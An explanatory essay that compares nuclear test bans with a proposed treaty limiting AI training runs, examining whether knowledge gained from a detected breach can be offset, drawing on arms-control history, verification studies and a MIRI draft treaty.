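# Irreversible knowledge gained from prohibited nuclear tests and AI training runs

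## Nuclear tests, AI training runs and what a ban on each forbids

A nuclear test is an explosion that a state sets off to learn something about a nuclear weapon, or to show the world that it has one. A training run is the computation that produces an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Most states have signed a treaty that bans nuclear tests, and some researchers have drafted one that would ban large training runs. Under either ban, other states may detect a violation, stop it and punish the violator, but the violator keeps what it learned. Arms-control thinkers have often held that the other side can recover from a detected nuclear test, because one test does not win a war and there is time to respond. How far this is true of tests, and whether it is also true of training runs, depends first on what each activity produces.

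### What a nuclear test is for

States have set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since 1945, more than half of them by the United States, according to *The CTBT at 30* (Arms Control Association, 2026), the text of a speech by the group's director, Daryl Kimball. States often tested to check a design. A nuclear weapon explodes in about a millionth of a second, under conditions that no laboratory fully reproduces, and a small error can cut its power to a fraction of what was intended. In July 1945, American designers tested a plutonium device in New Mexico because they were unsure that its shell of conventional explosives would squeeze the core evenly. They trusted their simpler uranium bomb enough to drop it on Hiroshima without a test.

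So the need for a test depends on how much a new design differs from designs its makers already trust. Even experienced nuclear powers cannot deploy new models in full confidence without testing them, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Fact Sheet* (2017). A state's design range is the set of weapons it can deploy with confidence because they closely resemble ones it has tested.

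Tests also check the computer codes that weapons laboratories use to simulate explosions. These codes contain approximations that physicists tune against measurements from real explosions, so a good measurement improves predictions about devices that nobody has exploded. Safety tests check whether a fire or a stray bullet that set off the conventional explosive at one point would also start a nuclear explosion. The testers hope for almost no nuclear energy. Other tests serve as political displays. Pakistan's tests in May 1998, a little over two weeks after India's, were a message to India as well as an experiment.

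The yield of a nuclear explosion is the energy it releases, measured in tons or kilotons (kt) of TNT; the Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kt. A fission weapon gets its energy by splitting uranium or plutonium nuclei in a chain reaction. A boosted weapon is a fission weapon with a little heavy-hydrogen gas in its core, which fuses and releases neutrons that split more of the uranium or plutonium. A thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, uses a fission explosion to compress and ignite a separate stage containing fusion fuel.

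### What the test ban covers, and where it stands

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) opened for signature in September 1996. Under Article I, reprinted in full in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), each party promises not to set off any nuclear explosion, whether or not it is a weapon test. It must also prevent such explosions anywhere under its control, and must not cause, encourage or take part in one elsewhere. The wording follows Article I of the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article I*. The CTBT also bans underground tests, which the older treaty left legal, and makes no exception for peaceful explosions.

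The treaty text does not define a nuclear explosion. According to Kimball's October speech, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China all take the ban to cover any test that produces a self-sustaining fission chain reaction. This "zero-yield" reading permits simulation on any scale and subcritical experiments, in which scientists shock plutonium or uranium with explosives without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The treaty forbids the explosion itself, so under its terms a state may own weapons, design new ones on a computer and study the records of its old tests indefinitely. The text does not oblige a state that tests in breach of the treaty to hand over or destroy the measurements.

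The CTBT has not entered into force because only 35 of the 44 listed states whose ratification it requires have ratified it. The other nine are China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)*). Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Support elsewhere is close to universal. In the speech *The CTBT at 30*, Kimball (2026) counted 188 signatures and found no state openly violating the treaty. The treaty's preparatory organisation, the CTBTO, announced the 179th ratification in July 2026 in *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region*.

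A worldwide network of monitoring stations already operates provisionally and works better than the treaty's negotiators expected. But short-notice on-site inspections become available only once the treaty is in force, which still requires nine ratifications. Until then, a very small explosion might escape detection or lead to a dispute that nobody can settle.

In one current argument of this kind, the US government alleges that China conducted a very low-yield test in 2020, and President Trump has accused Russia of testing too. Both countries deny it, as Lederer (2026) reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*. In late 2025 Trump ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, but it was never quite clear what he meant. In the podcast episode *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out that he had addressed the order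 to the Department of War, although the Department of Energy tests nuclear weapons, and that some people took it to concern missiles and other delivery systems. By September 2026 the administration had taken no active steps that year towards explosive testing, though Kimball believed that the White House was still exploring its options. The last American explosive test was in 1992.

One argument against a new American nuclear test is that other states would follow and gain a chance to catch up in their knowledge of nuclear weapons. Experts agreed on this in Losey's *Experts* (2025), an article for Defense News. The argument seems right, since the United States already has records of more than a thousand tests and probably has less to learn from another one than its rivals do.

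### What a training run produces

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights. The biggest models have hundreds of billions or trillions of them. At the start of training the weights are random. The computer takes a batch of data, such as passages of text, and calculates the model's prediction for each next word. It measures the error, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it, and goes on to the next batch. Developers call this first, broad phase pre-training. Later runs, called post-training, adjust the resulting model, for instance to follow instructions or to reason at length.

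The size of a run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, each one a FLOP (short for floating-point operation). For language models a common rule of thumb is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of words or word-pieces in the training data).

The factor of six is the sum of roughly two operations per weight to make each prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weight. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 2.4 trillion word-pieces therefore takes about 10^24 FLOP.

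At the end of a training run, the developer has a file of weights. The weights and the code to run them make up the model, and anyone who obtains the file can copy it. The developer also has methods, the transferable know-how of training: architectures, algorithms, data recipes, settings, and a record of what failed. A third party without the file or the methods can still acquire some of the model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on the first one's outputs. Anyone who hears that the run succeeded also learns that such a model can be built.

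A training run leaves a working model, whereas a nuclear test destroys the device and leaves measurements. Those measurements are useful only to a state that goes on to build weapons.

### What a ban on training might look like

No international ban on AI training is in force, and as of early December 2026 none is close. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of the SIPRI Yearbook, found that many international conversations on AI and security in 2025 were still exploratory, focused on agreeing terms and identifying the main concerns. The United States does not think global controls are needed, while China is open to oversight within the United Nations, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). The two governments agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz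 (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In November their presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement concerns how armed forces use AI and would not stop anyone from training a model.

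A worked example of a ban on AI training runs has to come from a proposal. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe, published the text of a possible treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would lead the treaty, and other states would join. It defines a training run as any computation that optimizes an AI's parameters, which includes fine-tuning and distillation as well as training from scratch.

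Article IV of the draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the state must first report the code, the data and the expected size to an international technical body, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing at the site. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission. Post-training is limited to 10^23 FLOP. Any further training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training, so developers cannot get around the limits by continuing to train an existing model. The technical body may grant exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Other articles restrict research and provide for enforcement.

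These limits are low. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so a developer could not lawfully repeat its training. By 2025 developers had trained some 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft. The drafters give two reasons for caution: nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and better algorithms keep reducing the computation that a given ability requires, historically by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that took 10^25 FLOP would take 10^24 about two years later. The technical body could therefore change the thresholds, though the United States or China could veto a change.

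Counting operations is feasible only because the chips are scarce and expensive. The draft would put every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about $500,000 of hardware in 2025, into a monitored facility. At their rated speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. Real runs are a good deal slower. Someone with one hidden cluster of that size could therefore evade the reporting rule fairly easily, but would need more than two years to break the ban itself.

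Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped American and Soviet underground tests at 150 kt. It is closer to a limit on training compute than the CTBT is, because the CTBT's zero-yield rule rests on the physical fact that a chain reaction either sustains itself or does not, and no comparable change happens to a model at 10^24 FLOP. The compute limit is a proxy for a danger that nobody can yet measure directly, and developers may learn nearly as much from a run just below it as from one just above.

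The draft resembles the CTBT in another respect. A party that discovers a run above the limits must report and halt it, and the run may resume only with approval. The paragraph that sets out this rule does not mention the weights the run has already produced.

### Three meanings of "recoverable"

People who disagree about whether a breach is recoverable often mean different things by "recoverable". They may mean that the knowledge can be erased, so that the violator knows and holds no more than before. They may mean that the advantage can be offset, so that the violator gains nothing lasting from what it still knows, or that the harm the ban was meant to prevent can be averted. In arms control, a recoverable breach is normally one whose advantage the injured parties can offset, even if the violator keeps what it learned.

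Suppose a state tests a new, lighter warhead that would let it fit more on each missile. Seismic stations detect the explosion the same day. The warhead needs several more years before it can enter service, and in that time the state's rival disperses its missiles and builds more of them, until the new warhead would make no difference in a war. But the designers still have their measurements from the test and could return to them in thirty years.

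A remedy doesn't necessarily avert the harm, and it can also do damage. If the rival responds with its own test, the balance between the two may hold while the general restraint on testing collapses. Kimball expects this kind of chain reaction if any major power resumes testing.

The gap between offsetting an advantage and averting harm can be even wider with AI. A government that mainly fears falling behind could accept a remedy that brought its own models up to the violator's level. For the MIRI researchers, that remedy would add to the danger, because they are worried about the model itself, whoever owns it. They want to stop "before dangerous AI systems have been trained". They argue that once such a system exists, limits on training are no longer enough, and governments would also have to control the running of models.

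## The case that a detected nuclear test can be recovered from

American officials in the 1980s used "effective verification" as the standard for deciding whether a treaty was safe to sign even if the other side might cheat. Paul Nitze, who advised the Reagan administration on arms control, defined the term at the Senate's 1988 hearings on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of land-based missiles. He said the United States had to be able to detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively" and so deny the other side the benefit. David Hafemeister (2008), who had worked on test-ban monitoring for the State Department, the Senate and the National Academy of Sciences, quoted this definition and applied it to nuclear tests in the Arms Control Association's *The Comprehensive Test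 Ban Treaty*.

Under Nitze's standard a state does not have to catch every violation, or undo the ones it catches. It only has to be quick enough. A breach is recoverable if

time to detect + time to decide + time to respond < time the violator needs to turn the breach into a usable advantage.

For a nuclear test, the first of these periods can be very short. Five hours after North Korea's first test in 2006, the US Geological Survey published a good estimate of its location. The period on the right usually lasts years.

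The idea predates Nitze's phrase. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), American officials in the 1970s called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they could detect militarily significant violations in time to offset them. Reagan's officials thought this too lax and wanted to detect minor violations too, because the Soviet Union could otherwise commit them at will. Nitze's definition left out minor violations again. During the hearings on the START treaty on long-range weapons, Secretary of State James Baker restored them by adding that the United States should also detect patterns of marginal violations. His addition is useful for a test ban because a series of very small tests would be such a pattern.

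When the Senate considered and rejected the CTBT in 1999, the physicist Sidney Drell used almost the same words as Nitze. He testified that the United States could monitor any testing that might undercut its security "in time to take prompt and effective counteraction", as the Federation of American Scientists reported. But C. Paul Robinson, the director of Sandia National Laboratories, said the United States would be at "an intolerable disadvantage" if it kept strictly to zero yield while others tested up to the limit of detection. The two disagreed mainly about how much a state can gain from tests too small to detect.

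Writing on AI prohibitions implicitly assumes that a detected breach is recoverable, so that governments can still do something useful once they have found it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten ways to detect unauthorised training runs and data centres, and lists enforcement among the topics for future work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also concentrates on detecting covert violations and leaves enforcement out of its scope. However, the 2025 report does propose gaining time by using verification and enforcement to make a prohibited run take more than a hundred times as long. A three-month run would then take 25 years, and inspectors would have a good chance of finding it before it finished. Inspectors may spot the preparations for a nuclear test, but the test itself is over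 in an instant, so any recovery has to come afterwards.

### Restorative and punitive measures

Nitze's standard leaves open what the response should be. Fred Iklé, a strategist at the RAND Corporation who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had addressed that question more than 25 years earlier. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection deters potential violators only if they fear that the consequences will outweigh their gains. He developed the argument in a 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?", which was almost entirely about the proposed nuclear test ban. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, describes the article in detail.

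Iklé described two kinds of military response to a violation. Restorative measures return the injured state to the military position it would have held without the agreement. After a test, the obvious one is to resume testing. Punitive measures leave the violator worse off than if it had complied. The injured states would take the breach as evidence of aggressive intent, give up negotiated restraint and spend more on their forces.

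Restorative measures are enough to make a breach recoverable, but Iklé thought them a poor deterrent. From the violator's point of view, the bet is "heads you lose, tails we're even". Suppose a violator gains G if its test goes undetected, and the chance of detection is p. If the injured state only restores the balance, the violator's expected gain is (1 − p)G, which is above zero unless detection is certain. If the injured state also imposes a loss L, the violator can expect to lose by cheating once pL is greater than (1 − p)G. L must therefore exceed a ninth of G if the chance of detection is 90%, and nine times G if it is 10%. This calculation leaves out the cost of the test and any disgrace, but it explains why a state might break a ban repeatedly even if its rivals could recover every time.

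A state that intends to respond to another's nuclear test with its own needs a test site and people who know how to use it. In 1963, two years after the Soviet Union ended an informal testing moratorium, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff made their support for the Limited Test Ban Treaty conditional on four safeguards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2008). These were the ability to resume atmospheric testing promptly, an aggressive programme of underground tests, laboratories good enough to attract and keep scientists, and better monitoring. President Kennedy's assurance to Senate leaders that the country would observe the safeguards was instrumental in getting the treaty approved.

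President Clinton attached six safeguards to the CTBT in 1995, including a "basic capability to resume nuclear test activities". Another was the understanding that the president would be prepared to leave the treaty if the United States could no longer certify a key type of weapon as safe or reliable. That condition concerns faults in American weapons, but a working test site would be just as useful for responding to another country's breach. It shortens the response time and gives a rival that knows of it less reason to cheat. The capability has to be maintained, however, and the last American test was 34 years ago. In the 1999 debate, six former defense secretaries asked the Senate to consider what would happen after 30 years without tests, when the country would depend on people who had never designed or tested a nuclear weapon.

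### How hard it is to hide a useful series of tests

The best technical support for the view that a detected test can be recovered from is *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a report by a committee of the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science. The report concludes that Russia and China probably could not deploy new types of strategic weapon outside their design range without several multi-kiloton tests, and that other states could not trust a modern two-stage thermonuclear weapon without tests of that size. It also concludes that such tests would probably be detectable even if the tester tried to hide them, provided that the United States funded its own monitoring properly and the international monitoring network was complete.

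Monitoring agencies usually quote the yield at which they would detect nine tests out of ten. A state planning to cheat wants the reverse, a yield at which nine out of ten would escape. The committee worked out both for the international network as it stood in 2007, using a standard relation for hard rock in regions that carry seismic waves well:

seismic magnitude = 4.45 + log₁₀(yield in kilotons).

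Across Asia, Europe and North Africa, the network had a 90% chance of detecting a magnitude 3.4 explosion (about 90 tons) and a 10% chance of detecting a magnitude 3.0 explosion (about 35 tons). A tester therefore had to cut the yield by a factor of almost three to lower the chance of detection from 90% to 10%.

The more tests a state conducts, the more likely it is to be detected. If it has a 90% chance of evading detection on each test, its chance of evading detection on all n tests is 0.9ⁿ, which is 81% for two tests, 73% for three, and less than 50% for seven.

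This multiplication is correct only if the tests are independent, and they may well not be. If the main doubt is whether a method of concealment works at all, one success makes the next more likely, and three tests could be nearly as easy to hide as one. But a longer programme involves more people and more digging, which gives spies and satellites more to find. The figures are best taken as an illustration of why a series is riskier than a single test.

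The most promising method of concealment is decoupling, setting off the device inside a large underground chamber. In an ordinary underground test, the device sits tightly against the rock and much of the shock passes into the ground. In a big enough chamber, most of the energy raises the gas pressure instead, so the seismic signal is much weaker. The best result on record is an American test of 1966 in a salt cavity in Mississippi, where 380 tons produced a seismic signal like that of 5.4 tons, a reduction by a factor of 70. For hard rock the committee assumed a factor of 20 to 40, although nobody had tried a decoupled nuclear explosion in it. Multiplying the 35 tons by that range gives 0.7 to 1.4 kt. The committee judged that a state could not credibly hide even a decoupled test much above 1 kt. At Novaya Zemlya, Russia's Arctic test site, nearby stations are so sensitive that the limit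 is about 200 tons.

The chamber must also be large. According to Hafemeister, its radius in metres must be more than 25 times the cube root of the yield in kilotons. A 1 kt test therefore needs a cavity more than 50 metres across, and a 10 kt test needs one more than about 108 metres across. Hafemeister knew of no country that had fully decoupled a nuclear explosion in a cavity dug for the purpose. The Mississippi cavity was left by an earlier, larger explosion.

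To hide a test, a state must do six things: evade the seismometers, keep the yield from overshooting, conceal the excavated rock from satellites, hide any sinking of the ground, trap the radioactive gas and avoid human informants. Hafemeister supposed that a state could manage each with 90% confidence. Its chance of managing all six would then be 0.9⁶, or 53%, and its chance of doing so three times in a row would be 15%. These figures assume that the tasks are independent, but 90% per task is generous for a country that has never tested.

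This argument has gaps for single tests and for very small ones. As the National Research Council acknowledged, a single test may be worth the risk to a state that wants to confirm a repair to a warhead or check a first implosion bomb, and the growing chance of detection over repeated tests then gives no protection. Tests below about a ton are essentially impossible to detect from a distance. The committee could find no significant advantage in such small tests, a finding that also answers Robinson. It judged that they might help Russia maintain or modernise its existing weapons, but were unlikely to give it new strategic capabilities outside its test experience.

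### From a successful test to a deployed force

If a state completes its tests and the device works, designers must still turn it into a warhead that fits a missile and survives the flight. Factories must produce the warhead in numbers, which takes plutonium or enriched uranium. The missile needs its own flight tests, and the state must build launchers and train crews. The 2008 Congressional Research Service report put the time needed to develop and deploy new weapons at "many years".

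The National Research Council's survey of Russian and Chinese forces, made around 2011, has examples of how slow this can be. Russia had only one operational submarine of its new Borei class, and it had no missiles, after failed tests of the Bulava missile meant for it. China's first Jin-class submarine appeared to be ready, but its JL-2 missile was not. The Chinese navy also had limited means of communicating with submarines at sea and no experience of patrols with live warheads. Russia had been developing a nuclear cruise missile, the Kh-102, for more than ten years without deploying it.

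A rival can watch much of this work and has years to prepare. But these were all delays in delivery systems, so a state that already has a reliable missile and needs only a lighter warhead would move faster.

The committee also thought it highly likely that the United States could counter threats from clandestine weapons work without testing again. For example, it considered a new Russian low-yield weapon for battlefield use. Russia could almost certainly field one from old designs without a test, and if the United States then wanted something comparable, its own test record would very probably be enough. Responding without a test would also avoid setting off a chain of further tests.

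The committee's reassurance applied only to small, evasive tests that might go undetected. It was confident that monitors would catch large tests, but it thought that a general return to full-yield testing would probably present new strategic threats. Whether the United States would then have to test would, in its view, depend on "complex technical and political factors".

Hafemeister drew a stronger argument for recoverability from an earlier analysis of the START treaties for the Senate. The analysis found that even massive cheating would have added little to Soviet or Russian ability to damage American strategic forces, because enough of those forces would survive on land, at sea and in the air. On this account, the injured state does not have to hurry, because it built most of its response long before the breach. This is probably the best reason to think the United States could recover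 from another nuclear power's test.

The case for recovery depends on having a large arsenal. *FMCT Verification* (Ford, 2009) made this point about other proposed agreements, a ban on producing fissile material and complete nuclear disarmament. If China had 200 to 300 weapons, secretly gathering material for 30 more would not entirely upend the balance. In a world without nuclear weapons, a violation would become militarily significant "essentially immediately", because any weapon at all would matter. A country's first nuclear test would not necessarily have the same effect. According to the 2012 study, a country with a modest industrial base could confidently build and deploy a simple fission weapon without any test, provided it had the plutonium or uranium. For such a country, getting that material is the dangerous step, so a response that waits for the test comes late.

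### The alleged Chinese test of June 2020

Nitze's standard is of little use if the injured states cannot agree whether a test took place. In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test at its old Lop Nur test site in June 2020. American officials say that China decoupled the explosion to weaken the seismic signal. They made the accusation while calling for a new, broader arms-control treaty (Singh 2026, *US says it conducted experiment*, Reuters). China called the accusation "entirely unfounded" and an attempt to invent excuses for new American tests.

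According to Kimball, available data from the CTBTO's network and from civilian seismic stations are inconclusive. For an event this small, the network may be unable to distinguish a nuclear explosion from a chemical one or an earthquake. Because the treaty is not in force, nobody could demand an on-site inspection.

On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the American agency responsible for nuclear weapons, set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve the detection of decoupled tests. NNSA (2026) announced that it had released tracer chemicals and recorded the explosion with seismometers, infrasound and electromagnetic sensors, and gas samplers, and that it would use the data to check and refine its detection models. The 2012 committee had recommended such research, but had also warned that most data on decoupling came from chemical explosions, whose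 energy is far less concentrated than that of nuclear ones. The Nevada explosion was also chemical. Its data may make the next suspicious signal easier to interpret, but cannot by themselves settle what happened in 2020.

Someone who thinks test breaches are recoverable can reply that the standard was never meant for cases like this. The 2012 committee expected that a very small test by an established nuclear power, like the one alleged here, might go undetected, and it thought such tests would not force the United States to resume its own. The committee may well be right, but it also said it was unclear how China might use low-yield tests, and more than five years passed between the alleged test and the public accusation. The delay did no harm if China learned little from the test, but if it learned something important, it has had those years to use it. Outsiders do not know how much China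 learned, or even whether there was a test at all.

### Whether the injured states would respond

Even clear evidence does not guarantee a response. In its 2011 report, the Congressional Research Service pointed out that judging a treaty verifiable does not establish whether the United States can or would respond to a violation. In the 1970s and 1980s, many American analysts opposed treaties with the Soviet Union because they believed the United States lacked either the military means or the political will to respond to violations.

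Iklé had doubted it from the start. Roberts recounts that Iklé expected sanctions to be hard to keep up, because the injured government might value other policies more than punishing something already done. He expected little help from world opinion, since people forget quickly. In his view, a government could deter violations only by showing it was ready for a "double sacrifice": a heavier defence budget and the risk of a more intense arms race.

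Roberts thought that conditions had improved in one respect by 2001, because treaties had acquired specialised bodies to deal with violations and the UN Security Council had taken on a role. But most newer treaties had many parties, and a violation that threatens one region may not worry the others enough to make them help enforce the treaty. Governments also doubted American evidence. In the 1980s, many allies did not believe the Reagan administration's allegation that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Roberts added that some governments find it more convenient to argue about evidence than to join in punishing anyone. They could do the same with the disputed evidence about June 2020. In a working paper on verification, Ifft called effective responses probably the weakest aspect of verification regimes.

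A lack of political will weakens punishment much more than restoration. A country with a large and secure arsenal can use its existing forces to deny a tester most of the military benefit, without allies and with little new money. Punishment requires allies, new money, and governments that stay angry for years. If it fails, the tester may still gain no lasting advantage, but it will have lost very little by testing.

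## The case that what a test teaches is permanent

A country that tests a nuclear weapon keeps what it learns, even if a rival offsets the military benefit. Those who call a test irreversible for this reason can point to the weapons laboratories, which still use results from decades ago. They can also cite 1961, when the Soviet Union ended a moratorium of almost three years and conducted more than 40 tests in two months, while the United States had prepared nothing comparable.

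### What a tester learns

Instruments near a test device record the explosion in the moment before it destroys them, measuring the energy released, the speed of the reaction and the behaviour of materials under extreme pressure and heat. The laboratory uses these measurements to correct its simulation codes, and it can check any later code against them, even one written decades after the explosion. An old record may therefore be worth more to a laboratory with modern computers than it was to the people who made it.

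A successful test also gives designers and generals confidence in the weapon, though one success is limited evidence that it is reliable. A device that failed one time in five would still pass a single test 80% of the time, and three in a row about half the time. Designers can be more confident than these odds suggest, because they also measure how the device worked. Even so, the National Research Council committee noted that nuclear powers have historically tested each type of weapon several times before trusting it.

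### What tests of different sizes can teach

The committee also estimated what a state could learn from underground tests of different yields while trying to avoid detection. It separated states with long test experience or sophisticated designers from the rest. The table below summarizes its estimates. Each row adds to the rows above it, and an experienced state can do everything that an inexperienced one can. The last row covers yields above 10 kt, although the report misprints it as "<10 kt".

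| Yield | Chance of hiding the test | Inexperienced state | Experienced state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 ton | Likely to escape detection | Practice with weapons-physics experiments | Safety tests; checks on some simple fission designs, on codes and on existing weapons |
| 1 to 100 tons | May escape detection, depending heavily on location | Safety tests; limited improvements to simple fission weapons | Weapons with yields well below a kiloton |
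| 100 tons to 1 kt | Poor unless the tester muffles the explosion | Better fission designs; confidence in some small ones | Proof tests of compact weapons up to 1 kt; checks on some untested designs |
| 1 to 10 kt | Unlikely to succeed | First work on low-yield boosted weapons; eventually some low-yield thermonuclear ones | Full development of low-yield boosted weapons and some low-yield thermonuclear ones |
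| Above 10 kt | None | Eventually, full development of boosted and thermonuclear weapons | New types of boosted and thermonuclear weapon; advanced strategic concepts |

In tests with yields below a ton, an inexperienced state mostly gets practice, while an experienced one can already check parts of its codes. Between 1 and 100 tons, an inexperienced state can make its first-generation weapons somewhat lighter and more efficient. Tests between 100 tons and 1 kt are the biggest problem for monitors, because the results begin to matter for real weapons and a skilled tester still has some chance of hiding the explosion. Above 1 kt, an experienced state can develop new weapons almost without constraint, but it will very probably be caught.

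In every row, the experienced state learns more from an explosion of the same size because it has accumulated earlier measurements to compare with the new ones and has better codes to put them into. An inexperienced state starts with less and usually needs more tests to get as far, which is presumably why the word "eventual" recurs in its column. The committee nevertheless thought inexperienced states were the most likely to decide that even one multi-kiloton test was worthwhile, whether or not it was hidden.

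The committee warned that any table of this kind oversimplifies. But if this one is roughly right, monitors are almost certain to detect the tests from which a state would learn the most. Better monitoring may deter a state from conducting those tests, but it cannot erase what the state learns if it conducts them anyway.

### Why the design range widens for good

Under a test ban, according to the committee, a state that wants reliable weapons has to stay within its design range. Suppose that T is the set of a state's successful tests and R(T) is the resulting range. If the state conducts one more successful test, t, then

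R(T) ⊆ R(T ∪ {t}).

After a test, a state's designers can propose with confidence every weapon they could before, and usually some new ones. Sanctions, a rival's tests or a return to the ban may make the new weapons too expensive to build or useless in war, but the designers can still propose them with the same confidence.

American work since 1992 supports this. The United States has maintained its weapons without new nuclear tests through stockpile stewardship, a programme of simulation and non-nuclear or subcritical experiments. According to the National Research Council, the programme's tools let designers use old test results in future weapons work.

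France went further and designed new warheads on the basis of its last tests. It conducted a final series in the Pacific in 1995, signed the CTBT the next year and later dismantled the test site. In 2008 the French government announced that new warheads would replace the old ones as they aged, because it could not guarantee exact copies without testing. The replacements would follow a "robust warhead" concept that French designers had validated in the 1995 series. France broke no treaty by testing when it did, but its example suggests that closing a violator's test site would not undo a breach, since France closed its own and kept using the results.

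Governments have hurried to test nuclear weapons before a halt, which they would have had little reason to do if they expected the results to be useful only briefly. In March 1958, when the United States was considering a halt, an official working group called it undesirable to stop before the end of that year's Hardtack series. The group's report, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, said that by then the country would have tested warhead designs in every weight class from 100 to 20,000 pounds. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) recounts that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all fitted in last-minute tests that September and October.

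However, a test widens the range only around the design tested. During the testing years the United States studied some advanced weapon concepts that it never turned into weapons, mainly because the armed forces had no requirement for them. The National Research Council thought that turning them into weapons now would probably still take several multi-kiloton tests, even after more than a thousand American explosions. A state can also lose confidence in a design it had trusted. Soon after the 1958 moratorium began, American laboratories recognised safety problems in weapons already in production. Measurements are also useful only while somebody knows how to interpret them. "For good" therefore means that other states cannot narrow the range, at least by the usual remedies, though the state itself may still let it shrink.

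### The Soviet resumption of September 1961

In the moratorium of 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union made parallel promises not to test while they negotiated a treaty in Geneva. The Soviet Union set off two small devices on 1 and 3 November, just after the talks had opened. President Eisenhower said that this released the United States from its promise, but that it would refrain from testing "for the time being". According to *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), there is no public evidence of another Soviet test until September 1961.

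Both sides kept learning in the meantime. American laboratories conducted 46 experiments to resolve the safety problems they had found. The nuclear yields were tiny, the largest equivalent to less than a hundredth of a pound of explosive, and Eisenhower ruled that the experiments were not weapon tests. Soviet physicists carried out similar experiments in 1958, 1960 and 1961 to study how uranium and plutonium behave under pressure. Such experiments would now violate the CTBT under its zero-yield reading.

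Soviet designers had also successfully tested a "new principle" for thermonuclear weapons in February 1958, which produced much more energy for a given weight. *An unearthly spectacle* (Wellerstein, 2021) describes how they later applied it to a 100-megaton bomb (a megaton is 1,000 kt), using a huge casing left over from a bomb that the government had cancelled and dismantled. The new bomb was the same size and weight as the cancelled one but more than twice as powerful.

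On 10 July 1961 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that he intended to resume testing that autumn. The physicist Andrei Sakharov objected that more tests were unnecessary, and Khrushchev angrily told him not to meddle in politics. A crisis over Berlin was coming to a head, and the United States had many times more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. Preparations at the test sites must have started well before this meeting. Experts cited by Jacobson and Stein thought the series had taken at least six months to prepare, and more likely a year or longer. American intelligence agencies also judged that work at the sites had gone on "for many months" in *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61, September 7* (1961, available from the State Department's Office of the Historian). But they dated the decision itself to late July, after Khrushchev had already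 told the scientists about it.

The United States had chosen not to prepare for testing. In February the Joint Chiefs of Staff had urged President Kennedy to resume testing if the negotiators did not reach agreement within 60 days. In August a scientific panel told him that the Soviet Union could have tested in secret, though no evidence showed whether it had, and that the United States had no urgent technical need to test. Kennedy reasoned that he could not keep large preparations secret and that, if they became known, the country would take all the blame for testing without having learned anything. That summer American negotiators offered to open their test sites to Soviet or neutral experts if the Soviet Union would do the same, but Soviet officials called the idea impractical.

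The Soviet Union announced on 30 August that it would resume testing, and the first explosion followed on 1 September. On 27 October the UN General Assembly asked the Soviet Union not to explode its giant bomb. The Soviet Union exploded it three days later, at half the designed power to reduce the fallout. Wellerstein gives the yield as 50 megatons, though American analysts at the time estimated 58.

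The Foreign Weapons Evaluation Group (1962), a panel of American weapons scientists under the physicist Hans Bethe, spent the winter working out what the Soviet Union had learned. The panel relied partly on radioactive debris that drifted out of the country. Three of the large explosions appeared to be proof tests of devices from 1958. Others tested new devices, and the panel concluded that twelve tests between 1.5 and 5 megatons should have given Soviet designers "very solid knowledge" of how thermonuclear weapons work. The Soviet Union also had a variety of boosted fission devices, but would need further tests to match lightweight American weapons.

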